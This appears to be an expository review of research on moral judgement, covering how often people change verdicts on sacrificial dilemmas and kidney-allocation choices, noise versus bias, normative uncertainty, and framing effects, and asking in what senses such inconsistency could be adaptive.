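# Whether Inconsistency in Human Moral Judgement Is Adaptive Under Normative Uncertainty

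## What is being asked when we ask whether moral inconsistency is adaptive?

A moral judgement is a person's verdict on whether an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. People may judge the same act differently a week later, or after someone rewords the question. Many philosophers and psychologists treat this variation as error, which a better judge would show less of. Others think it is a sensible, or at least useful, response to *normative uncertainty* (also called moral uncertainty), the state of not knowing which moral theory or principle is correct. Calling the variation adaptive expresses this second view, but the word has several meanings, and evidence that the variation is adaptive in one sense may not show that it is adaptive in another.

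In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave online participants a set of sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which the death of one person would save several others. In one of them, a visitor to a chemical plant notices poisonous gas leaking into a room with five workers, who cannot get out in time. The visitor can push a switch that sends the gas into a smaller room, where it will kill one worker instead. Participants rated whether she should push it, from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at the midpoint, and rated the case again six to eight days later. A hypothetical participant, Ruth, answers 2 in the first week and 6 in the second, having learned nothing new about the case or about ethics in between. About one in five actual participants crossed the midpoint on this dilemma.

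Nobody would criticise Ruth for ordering pasta one week and pizza the next. Her two verdicts on the switch seem more open to criticism because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, incompatible judgements about the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. They compare her situation to a disagreement between equally competent people, but hers is harder because she cannot dismiss the other party as less competent than herself.

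### Four kinds of inconsistency

Ruth gives different answers to the same moral question on different occasions, which is called *response instability*. A *framing effect* is a change in judgement caused by wording, order or question format while the morally relevant facts stay the same. If Ruth approves when asked whether to "save five workers" and objects when asked whether to "kill one worker", she has responded to the frame.

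In practice, instability and framing effects are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between weeks so participants would be less likely to recognise the stories. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and shuffled the patients' left-right positions and the order of their features each time. Because of these sensible precautions, two presentations of a case never match in every detail, so some of what researchers record as instability may be an unintended framing effect.

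People can also treat like cases unequally within a single sitting. In another of the dilemmas, a runaway railroad car will kill five people unless a man on a footbridge pushes a large bystander into its path. Suppose Ruth approves of the switch and condemns the push. Both acts trade one life for five, so she looks inconsistent to anyone who thinks that only the numbers matter. But that premise is contested, and her judgements look consistent to someone who thinks it is worse to use a person's body as a means of rescue than to redirect a threat.

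The remaining kind is a *cyclic preference*, in which a person ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. Suppose the visitor can also seal the leak by hand, but will die doing it. Ruth might think that diverting the gas is better than leaving it, because fewer people die; that sealing the leak is better than diverting the gas, because the only person who dies has volunteered; and that leaving the gas is better than sealing the leak, because nobody has to die for strangers. Each verdict has some merit, but together they leave her with no best option. Instability can also produce cycles by accident. If Ruth decided each of the three comparisons by an independent coin toss, two of the eight possible patterns would be cycles, so she would appear to have a cyclic preference a quarter of the time without having a settled one.

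Different moral traditions value consistency for different reasons. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the self-consistency of language models, links consistency to universalizability in deontological ethics (the ethics of duties), to stable preference orderings in consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and to integrity of character in virtue ethics. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified.

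A defence of one kind of inconsistency does not carry over to the others. Ruth can defend her different verdicts on the switch and the footbridge by naming a difference between the acts, but she cannot defend her two verdicts on the switch that way, because the act is the same. Any defence of response instability has to appeal to something about Ruth, whether her evidence, her doubts, or the limits of her mind.

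### Noise and bias

The best-known modern case for treating variable judgement as error is the book *Noise*, by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. It distinguishes *noise*, which is unsystematic scatter in judgements of the same case, from *bias*, which is systematic error in one direction. UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) illustrates the difference with a fingerprint analyst, who shows noise by calling the same print a match once and inconclusive another time, with no other information, and bias by changing the verdict after hearing what the ballistics evidence suggests.

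In an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the relation between them as an equation:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose, artificially, that the correct rating of the switch is 2. Ruth's ratings of 2 and 6 then have errors of 0 and 4. The average error, 2, is her bias, and each error lies 2 away from that average, which is her noise. The mean squared error is (0 + 16)/2 = 8, which is the squared bias plus the squared noise, 4 + 4. If the correct rating is 4 instead, her errors are −2 and 2, the bias disappears, and the mean squared error is 0 + 4. The noise is the same in both cases because it depends only on the spread of her ratings. This is why Kahneman can recommend measuring noise in organisations without knowing the right answers, which is useful in ethics, where people dispute them. It also means that noise can't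 be detected in a single judgement, such as Ruth's 6 taken alone.

Most of Kahneman's examples concern differences between people, such as judges who pass very different sentences for the same crime. Variation within one person is called *occasion noise*. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Occasion noise also occurs outside moral judgement. An extract from the book in Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) describes software developers who estimated how long the same task would take on two separate days, and whose two estimates differed by 71% on average.

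However, the software task will take some definite number of hours, while it is less obvious that the switch has a correct rating. Borrowing the word "noise" also raises a difficulty. Kahneman tells Nesterak that he and his co-authors define noise as "unwanted variability", and have in mind organisations that want to speak with one voice; he does not want all film reviewers to agree. If we call Ruth's change noise in that sense, we have already decided that she would be better off without it. If noise means only unsystematic scatter, that question stays open.

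### What a person can be uncertain about

Ruth's doubts might be about the facts. The dilemma stipulates that the gas will kill and that the switch works, but she may not quite believe it. Such *empirical* uncertainty can reverse a verdict. *How Likely Is it that I Would Act the Same Way* (2024) gives the example of a thief who turns out to be stealing food for a family, which could turn condemnation into praise. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) distinguishes the empirical question of whether fish feel pain from the normative question of whether it is permissible to eat them. Ruth could accept every fact about the plant and still be split between a theory on which the visitor must minimise deaths and a theory on which she must not turn a threat onto a bystander. Philosophers describe this split using *credences*, degrees of belief between 0 and 1.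 Ruth might have a credence of 0.55 in the first theory and 0.45 in the second.

Ordinary people may not be uncertain in this sense. Zanetti, a philosopher of science, holds that someone torn between moral theories must know what those theories are and what they prescribe, but Ruth may never have heard of a moral theory. *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* describes a form that fits her better, in which different parts of the brain generate different intuitions and compete to determine the verdict. More information might not help with this kind of uncertainty, and numbers between 0 and 1 may not describe it well.

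There is also uncertainty about models. Zanetti compares moral uncertainty with the uncertainty scientists face when they use mathematics to represent the world. Scientists face parametric uncertainty when they trust their equations but doubt the measured values that go into them. They face *model uncertainty* when they doubt the equations themselves, perhaps because a relevant variable is missing. Measuring the included variables more precisely will not remove this second kind of uncertainty. Zanetti is mainly interested in the models philosophers use to compare moral theories. One model puts the theories on a common scale of value, and another treats them as voters who rank the options. Ruth could know her credences exactly and still not know which model to use.

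The same problem arises with the situation itself. Nobody can consider everyone an act affects or follow its consequences forever, so people judge a simplified version. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) formalizes this. The *breadth* of a representation is the number of parties and interactions it keeps distinct, and its *depth* is the number of steps ahead the judge evaluates, with later steps discounted. The framework holds the values and the facts fixed, so the errors come only from the simplification.

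A made-up example shows how this could change Ruth's judgement. Suppose pushing the switch brings a net benefit of 4 immediately and a net harm of 1 in every later period, perhaps because workers stop trusting the plant's safety systems. With a discount factor of 0.9, the act is worth 4 − (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), with one term in the bracket for each period she looks ahead. The total is about 0.3 if she looks five periods ahead, so she approves, but about −0.2 if she looks six ahead, so she objects. Kanwal and colleagues use their framework to explain how people with the same values can disagree. It would explain equally well how Ruth could judge the same act differently in the second week, if she looked a little further ahead that time.

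### Three senses of "adaptive"

A choice can be rational from the person's own point of view without being the best one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* uses a case from Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint, or one of two others, B and C. One of these is a complete cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor cannot tell which is which. She ought to prescribe A, although she knows that it is not the best drug. Similarly, Ruth's two answers cannot both be correct, but they could both be rational, provided that her credences changed between the two weeks. If her credences changed but her evidence did not, her second answer fits her beliefs but may not fit her evidence, so whether it is rational may depend on which of the two it is judged against. If her credences did not change, her answers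 are even harder to defend. There are several competing rules for acting under moral uncertainty, but any rule that picks a single best option from her credences will pick the same one both times.

Moral inconsistency could be adaptive in the sense of being efficient for a mind with limited resources. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, treat human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources, and Lieder (2020) accordingly redefines rationality as using strategies that make the best of the mind's limited time and computing power. This standard applies to Ruth's method of judging more than to any one answer. Kanwal and colleagues supply a measure, *moral regret*, which is the expected loss from using a shortcut instead of unlimited reasoning. A method that sometimes gives opposite answers is efficient if no other method using the same resources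 has lower regret. This test is demanding because a fixed rule such as "save the greater number" also uses very few resources and never gives opposite answers.

"Adaptive" can mean *favoured by natural selection*. In this sense, a heritable disposition is adaptive if it increased reproductive success. Rating chemical-plant dilemmas did not help anyone's ancestors reproduce, so the claim has to be that some general flexibility in moral judgement did, and that Ruth's change of answer is an instance or a by-product of it. The word is also used more loosely. *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020) defends moral inconsistency partly on the ground that it helps our moral understanding adapt to changing conditions. That is a claim about how people and societies learn, and it could be true even if inconsistency had no effect on how many children anyone had.

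Consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for biological success. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* discusses examples from the biologist Alex Kacelnik and co-authors. Some animals keep trying food sources that yield less energy, as a way of monitoring their surroundings for change. Their choices look intransitive, which violates the consistency axioms of economics, but the habit benefits them. Female ruffs (a wading bird), by contrast, do worse when they conform to the constant-ratio rule, a consistency requirement on how often an animal chooses one option relative to another.

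Ruth's inconsistency can likewise be adaptive in one sense but not in another. Going with whichever consideration comes to mind first might be an efficient way to save effort, even if she would disown one of her answers on reflection. If she instead agonises for a fortnight over an imaginary gas leak and then changes her mind for a good reason, she is rational by her own standards but has used her time badly. A tendency to find convenient acts permissible could also help a person prosper while failing every standard that the person would endorse.

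With this many standards, it is easy to find one that a given behaviour meets. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues acknowledge the worry that without clear constraints everything could be explained as optimal in some form. They also note a problem with the efficiency standard. A mind that limits how much it thinks must decide how much thought to give to setting that limit, and so on without end, so real minds can be at most approximately optimal. An adaptive explanation of Ruth's behaviour means little until its defender has named the goal, the constraint and the alternatives open to Ruth.

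### Rival explanations

There are five plausible explanations for why Ruth's verdicts differed. She may have made an error because she was tired, misread the scale or was in a bad mood. She may have remained uncertain throughout, so that the deaths of the five weighed more with her on one day and the killing of the one on the other. She may have thought about the case in between and changed her mind for a reason. Self-interest may have influenced her verdict; *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) lists it among the causes of human moral inconsistency that researchers have studied, alongside emotion and cognitive distortion. Or she may think that the visitor may permissibly do either, and simply have picked one each time.

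| Explanation | When answers should change | Whether the change should last |
|---|---|---|
| Error | When attention, mood or surroundings differ, above all in close cases | No; the person drifts back to a usual answer |
| Standing uncertainty | When the considerations on each side nearly balance | No; answers keep moving until the doubt goes |
| Reasoned change of mind | After reflection, discussion or a new argument | Yes |
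| Self-serving flexibility | When the person's own stake in the verdict changes | As long as the stake does |
| Equally permissible options | Whenever the person has to pick one | No, and the person would accept either answer |

The clearest way to identify a reasoned change of mind is to ask a third time. Suppose Ruth has no new reasons and each week has an 80% chance of approving of the switch, regardless of her earlier answers. After one approval and one objection, the chance that she approves in the third week is still 80%. If instead an argument persuaded her in the second week, she should keep objecting. Self-interest is also fairly easy to test for, but it is unlikely to explain this case because Ruth has nothing to gain from either answer.

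The other three accounts are much harder to separate, because all of them predict that people waver most over close cases. If Ruth approves with probability p on each occasion, her answers in two different weeks will conflict with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 2% when p is 0.99, 18% when it is 0.9, and 50% when it is 0.5. So if instability rises with difficulty, the judge could be careless and near a tipping point, or thoughtful and in real doubt. Better tests would vary something other than difficulty. Rest and concentration should reduce error but not standing uncertainty. If Ruth considers the options exactly tied, letting the visitor save a sixth worker should settle her answer, but it may not if she regards them as incommensurable, meaning that no common measure ranks them. The response format matters too. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's scale let undecided participants answer "Neither",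 whereas the kidney study forced a choice between two patients, so participants who thought them equally deserving could not say so.

Standing uncertainty does not by itself make anyone change an answer. With a credence of 0.55 in the theory that favours the switch, Ruth could approve of it every week for the rest of her life and be no less uncertain. Her judgements will vary only if something turns her doubt into different answers on different days. She might, for instance, be *probability matching*, choosing each option in proportion to her credence that it is right, or different considerations might be salient each time. A defence of her inconsistency has to justify that extra step as well as the doubt.

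Records of choices may not be enough to settle which account is true. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Mental fatigue would produce this pattern, but so would the gradual construction of a preference, where people begin with a complicated view and simplify it as they discover what they care about. Early answers are the better guide to what a person thinks if the cause is fatigue, and late answers are better if the person is still constructing a preference. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. That would help, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that people's insight into their own judgements is often inaccurate.

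## How often do people change their answer to the same moral question?

Psychologists often give a questionnaire to the same people twice to find out whether it measures anything lasting. They call the correlation between the two sets of scores *test-retest reliability*. It is 1 if the first scores predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't help predict them. Psychologists conventionally consider 0.70 or more adequate. Studies that repeat moral questions to learn about the people answering them are much rarer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong knew of only one before their own.

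For *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) asked 122 adults yes-or-no questions about five sacrificial dilemmas, then asked them again at least eight days later. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further samples, of 130 and 327 people, each person made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to change how readily people endorse a sacrifice. People who endorsed it more than others in one context tended to do so in the rest, and participants' aggregated judgements were almost perfectly consistent. Helzer and colleagues concluded that moral judgements are robustly consistent, at least in how utilitarian they are (how far they favour whatever does the most good overall).

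Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found the same correlation but drew a much more pessimistic conclusion. The 288 people in their main analysis rated six dilemmas on the seven-point scale in two sessions about a week apart. The correlations between sessions averaged 0.66, ranging from 0.55 for the gas leak to 0.74 for a case in which a mother must smother her crying baby to stop soldiers from finding a group of villagers. But 49% of the ratings changed, by almost two points on average, and 14% crossed the midpoint, from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it or the reverse. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, so these were not just small shifts around the middle of the scale. A further 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint, "Neither", which means that about a quarter of the verdicts changed in kind and not only in strength.

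About 54% of participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts, and only 5% gave the same six ratings both times. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing each verdict, about 40% of participants would have reversed none, 40% one and 16% two. The actual figures were 46%, 33% and 16%, so there is little reason to think that a few erratic people produced most of the changes. When a rating changed but stayed on the same side of the midpoint, it became more extreme only 45% of the time, so participants were not simply growing more confident.

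### Steady scores and unsteady verdicts

The two teams could reach opposite conclusions partly because a correlation and a reversal rate measure different things. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. Suppose three participants rate the switch 1, 2 and 3 one week and 4, 5 and 6 the next, on a scale where ratings of 1 to 3 count as approval. The correlation is 1, although none of them still approves.

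Even without a general drift, a respectable correlation leaves room for many reversals. Suppose people's attitudes follow a bell curve in both weeks (strictly, a joint normal distribution), and the line between approving and objecting runs through the average. The proportion of people who land on opposite sides of the line in the two weeks is then

arccos(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the angle is in radians. For r = 0.66 this is 27%, and for the conventional 0.70 it is still 25%. Getting it down to 14% takes a correlation of 0.9. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants reversed less often than the formula suggests, probably because many of their ratings lay well away from the midpoint and some fell exactly on it.

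A correlation can also make judgements look less stable than they are. In one of the six dilemmas, a surgeon could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Only 8% of participants reversed their verdict on this dilemma, the fewest for any case, yet its correlation was just 0.61. The crying baby dilemma had more reversals, 12%, but a higher correlation, 0.74. Presumably most people condemned the surgeon both times, so there were few differences between participants that could persist from one session to the next.

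Averaging over several questions hides still more. If Ruth approves of the sacrifice in cases A, B and C one week, and in C, D and E the next, she has approved in three cases out of five both times. Her score is perfectly stable although she has reversed four verdicts. Random changes also cancel out as the number of questions grows. According to the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, the average of k comparable questions that correlate with one another at r has a reliability of

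kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Even if r is only 0.3, the average of 32 questions has a reliability of 0.93. Helzer and colleagues could therefore have found near-perfect consistency even if single verdicts were quite unstable. Their value of 0.66 was based on averages of five answers, so it is not equivalent to the other 0.66, which came from individual dilemmas.

Which figure matters depends on what one wants to know. The average is good enough for a psychologist who wants to know whether Ruth is more utilitarian than her neighbour, but it doesn't help Ruth much when she has to decide a particular case. Some researchers, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, classify people as utilitarian from a single dilemma, but about one person in seven would get a different classification a week later.

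### Did people change their minds for reasons?

To see whether the changes lasted, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session, and 241 people remained in the analysis. Answers were slightly steadier this time, with 12% of ratings crossing the midpoint. But the odds of a reversal were about five times as high for participants who had reversed their verdict earlier as for those who had not. When changes of any size were counted, the odds were about three times as high.

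If nothing has lastingly changed Ruth's view and she approves of the switch with a fixed probability p each week, the chance that two of her answers conflict is 2p(1 − p). The chance that she reverses twice in a row is p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which simplifies to p(1 − p). So after one reversal the chance of another is one half, however strongly she leans one way. If an argument had changed her mind, the chance of another reversal would be close to zero.

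The direction of the changes gives similar evidence. In a thesis on the same data, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that ratings that rose from one session to the next tended to fall in the one after, and vice versa. The slope of the later change on the earlier one was −0.39. If ratings only scattered around a fixed value for each person, the slope would be −0.5, because an unusually high rating in the second week adds to the first change and subtracts equally from the second. If every change were permanent and unrelated to the one before, the slope would be 0. Under a simple model that mixes the two, with equal scatter each week, a slope of −0.39 means that about 78% of the variance in weekly changes comes from temporary scatter and 22% from lasting change. Some of that lasting change may have come from reasoning.

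The results of the third session count against reasoned change as the usual cause of changed answers, but they fit noise and lasting uncertainty equally well. A tired participant who makes mistakes and a thoughtful one who is torn would both give answers that vary around a stable leaning. Distinguishing noise from uncertainty requires other evidence, such as whether a person's choices on one day form a consistent ranking.

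Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether reflective and open-minded people changed their answers more often, as they should have if reasons caused the changes. Participants completed scales measuring open-mindedness and enjoyment of mental effort, and attempted puzzles with tempting wrong answers. None of the three measures predicted changes in general, but people who enjoy mental effort reversed their verdicts slightly more often, and people who did well on the puzzles slightly less often. This test is weaker than the first because the effort scale had poor internal consistency, and because reflective people might make more reasoned changes but fewer careless ones, in which case the two effects would cancel.

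Finally, the researchers asked participants whether they had thought about or discussed any of the dilemmas outside the study. Nearly half had, and 16.2% said they had changed their minds as a result. Those who said this and did change a rating accounted for 16.7% of all changes between the first two sessions and 18.8% of the reversals, so they changed their answers only slightly more than everyone else. So either reasons had little to do with most changes, or people are poor at reporting when reasons played a part. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest a better experiment, in which participants read arguments against their own judgements between sessions.

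### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) studied choices between two actions, whereas sacrificial dilemmas ask people to choose between acting and doing nothing. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the same six pairs appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, elderly dependants, time on the waiting list, hours they could work after the transplant, and obesity. Nearly everyone agreed about three of the repeated pairs, but opinion was divided on the other three.

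The 52 participants in the analysis gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% of the time on the divided ones. All but five changed their answer to at least one repeated pair. Another study, with 19 participants and simpler patient descriptions, found less instability. Its participants gave their usual answer about 90% of the time on the one pair that really divided opinion.

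We need to convert these percentages before comparing them with the figures for the dilemmas. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time will contradict herself more than 14% of the time when asked twice, because either answer may be the unusual one. After allowing for differences between participants, there is about a 17–20% chance that two answers to the same divided pair conflict. That is at least as high as the 14% average for the dilemmas, even though participants saw these pairs repeatedly within two weeks.

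Boerstler and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was haste, but participants spent longer on their unusual answers to the divided pairs (11 to 14 seconds on average) than on their usual ones (9 to 10 seconds). The second was that people struggle to compare many features at once, but one of the easy pairs differed on all five features, as the divided pairs did, and answers to it were still 99% stable.

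The third explanation, that the calls were close, did better. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate a weight for every feature, with a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = Σ weight × (A's value − B's value)

Here P(A) and P(B) are the chances of choosing each patient, and the sum runs over the features. If the weighted features balance, the sum is 0 and the participant is equally likely to choose either patient. If the sum is 3, she chooses A about 95% of the time. Participants were less stable when the gap between the two patients was smaller, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between gap and stability on the divided pairs. Boerstler and colleagues note that some participants may have been indifferent between patients with close scores, and so had a consistent strategy that produced inconsistent answers.

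The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice of patient. On average, the predictions matched for 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models trained on a single session are imprecise, so even for an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions matched only 89% of the time. Predictions for different people matched 73% of the time, but those models were more precise because they were trained on all of a person's sessions. The gap between 80% and 89% is therefore a better guide to how much people's way of deciding changed than the gap between 80% and 73%.

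Keswani and colleagues repeated the design on a larger scale, with eight features per patient and up to five sessions. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. Their answers were most stable on two pairs in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Their answers were less stable when the two patients scored close together on the weights they gave the features, when they relied on more features, and when they took longer to answer.

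Random noise also flips answers most often in close cases, so Keswani and colleagues' inference that the instability is not just noise does not follow. Two of the associations may also be partly artificial. If someone answers erratically, a statistical model fitted to their answers will have no strong weights, so the patients will look close together and the weights will look evenly spread over many features. Boerstler and colleagues reduced the problem with closeness by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and still found that closeness mattered.

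People in the larger sample were unstable in different ways. Keswani and colleagues divided participants by whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether the models fitted to their sessions were stable.

| Answers | Models | Participants | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Began with few features and relied more and more on the most important one |
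| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more features, then narrowed them down |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features and kept changing their weights |

The cutoffs are the sample medians, so roughly half the participants count as unstable on each measure by definition. The 55 people with stable models but unstable answers are the most relevant to our question. They seem to have weighed the same considerations every time and still reached different verdicts. Persistent uncertainty would produce this pattern, but so would random error in a complicated calculation. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures answered faster than those 55, so they may have deliberated less.

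Keswani and colleagues then trained three kinds of AI model to predict the participants' choices. One, trained on each participant separately, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. A second, also trained on individuals, showed a similar gap. The third, a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, had a gap of 5 points, but its error rate was higher for every group.

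No model could avoid all of this extra error. If someone gives her usual answer to a question 80% of the time and departs from it at random, the best possible model is wrong 20% of the time. But random departures from a fixed tendency would not make predictions worse over time. For the participants who were unstable in both respects, the individual models' error rate rose with the number of choices since training in three of four tests, so at least some of these participants must have been changing how they decided.

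### Could the studies themselves be to blame?

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong take seriously the possibility that people's real moral judgements are stable and surveys fail to capture them. A seven-point scale produces some *measurement error* (the difference between a measured value and the true one), because a person with a fixed opinion may still hesitate between a 2 and a 3. This could account for many of the small shifts, but it is a less convincing explanation of reversals that cover half the scale.

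Careless answering could also explain some of the changes, though all these studies excluded people or sessions that failed attention checks. On the easy kidney pairs, a participant who clicked at random on one choice in ten would give the wrong answer about 5% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues found unusual answers on those pairs no more than 1% of the time, so random clicking can explain only about one percentage point of the 12 to 14 on the divided pairs. Mouse slips were rare too. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Subtler influences could still change answers to close cases without affecting easy ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention mood, tiredness, alcohol, social pressure and framing effects, but they did not test any of them.

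Many participants also dropped out. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong started with 461 people and analysed 241 in the third session, and Keswani and colleagues kept fewer than a third of their recruits. Those who stay to the end are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the published figures may understate how much people in general change their answers. However, dropout before the third session made little difference to the results of the first two. When Rehren recalculated them for only the 241 people who finished, the correlation was 0.67 and the reversal rate was still 14%.

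The cases were all hypothetical, which is harder to correct for. Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, report mixed evidence on whether people's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what they actually do. Many of the standard dilemmas are so unrealistic that participants find them funny, and implausibility can itself change their answers. The kidney choices are more realistic, but the people making them were neither doctors nor patients. People may answer more casually when nobody's life depends on it, in which case the studies exaggerate how unstable their judgements are. Memory has the opposite effect, since a participant who recognises a story may repeat last week's answer just to be consistent, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

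### Do other moral questions get steadier answers?

Rehren expected sacrificial dilemmas to be unusually unstable because they are designed to be difficult. To test this, he compared them with two questionnaires that ask whether people agree with general statements, such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving." The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven domains, including family, property and reciprocity. Two narrower scales extend the comparison. *Moral expansiveness short form* tests a measure of how widely people extend their moral concern, and *Moralized Rationality* tests a measure of how far people see relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter.

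| What people judged | Time between sessions | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Five dilemmas, averaged | At least 8 days | 0.66 |
| Six dilemmas, taken singly | 6–8 days | 0.55–0.74 |
| Moral Foundations, averaged by foundation | 37 days | 0.68–0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, averaged by foundation (another sample) | 30 days | 0.46–0.75 |
| Moral Foundations, single statements | About 2.5 years | 0.68–0.73 |
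| Morality-as-Cooperation, averaged by domain | 30 days | 0.66–0.87 |
| Moral expansiveness scale | 5 weeks | 0.61 |
| Moralized rationality scale | 2–4 months | 0.77 |

Correlations for the dilemmas fall well within the range for the other measures. So do those for older instruments that score the maturity of a person's moral reasoning, which Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite as 0.44 to 0.72. Reversal rates are also similar. In the sample that answered the Moral Foundations statements about two and a half years apart, between 13% and 20% of answers crossed the midpoint, depending on the foundation. Rehren concludes that dilemmas are not atypical.

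The difference in timing complicates this conclusion. If people reverse as many verdicts on dilemmas in one week as they do on general statements in two and a half years, dilemmas might be less stable. But reversals may hardly accumulate with time. If people's answers vary randomly around a fixed leaning, two answers a year apart conflict no more often than two answers a week apart. The Moral Foundations sample offers some support for this second reading. Its participants answered a third time, a year after the second, and their changes again tended to undo earlier ones. The slope was −0.32, which under the same simple model as before implies that temporary scatter accounted for about 64% of the variance in changes over that year. To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask the same people both kinds of question at the same intervals.

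## Do irrelevant details change moral judgements, and do people correct themselves?

Framing experiments are the best evidence for treating inconsistency as a fault, for two reasons. First, researchers know what changed people's answers, because they introduced the change themselves, and they choose one that hardly anyone would defend as a reason. When people change their answers from one week to the next, researchers can only guess whether the cause was, for example, a bad mood or a good argument. Second, framing effects are systematic, since a wording that makes people approve of an act today will probably do the same tomorrow.

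### Order and wording

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, surveyed 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). All participants rated Switch, in which someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. They also rated either Push, a version of the footbridge case, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into the boxcar's path.

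Participants rated Switch 3.2 on average when they saw it first, on the good side of neutral, and 4.2 when they saw it after Push or Drop, on the bad side. *Cohen's d* expresses such a gap as the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The order effect was 0.62 for Switch, 0.31 for Drop and 0.18 for Push. Seeing Push or Drop first made Switch look worse by more than seeing Switch first made those two look better. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review of earlier experiments, describes a similar pattern, in which people will make later judgements stricter but not more lenient.

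The same participants also answered versions of a problem that Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky made famous. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A will save 200 of them for certain, and Program B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Other participants read an equivalent description, that 600 people will die under Program A. Among the philosophers, 32% chose Program B when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% chose it when they described how many would die. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

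Some philosophers had hoped that their training would protect them from order and framing effects. To test this under favourable conditions, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the rest, but the effects were no smaller. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion, though those subgroups were small enough that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Still, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later research has confirmed that order effects influence philosophers too.

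Philosophers and disease problems might be special cases. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) gives a broader estimate by combining 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive descriptions of an option (lives saved) with negative ones (lives lost). The average effect was 0.50 when different people saw the two frames and 0.67 when the same people saw both, but these figures are not comparable because they were calculated differently. The original disease problem produced a somewhat larger effect (0.55) than everything else (0.46), and the effect was not significantly smaller when no lives were at stake.

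The published studies probably overstate the effect. Small studies with weak effects were conspicuously missing, and many results only just reached statistical significance, which suggests that researchers or journals had left out disappointing results. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 estimated results to fill the gap, the average fell to 0.22. If attitudes follow a bell curve and the two frames shift an evenly divided public equally far in opposite directions, an effect of 0.50 means that 40% approve under one frame and 60% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means 46% and 54%.

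Some irrelevant details have less influence than this. Experimenters have tried to make people's judgements harsher with foul smells, filthy rooms and disgusting film clips. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* concludes that order effects are probably real but that the evidence does not support these effects of disgust.

### When rating, choosing and matching disagree

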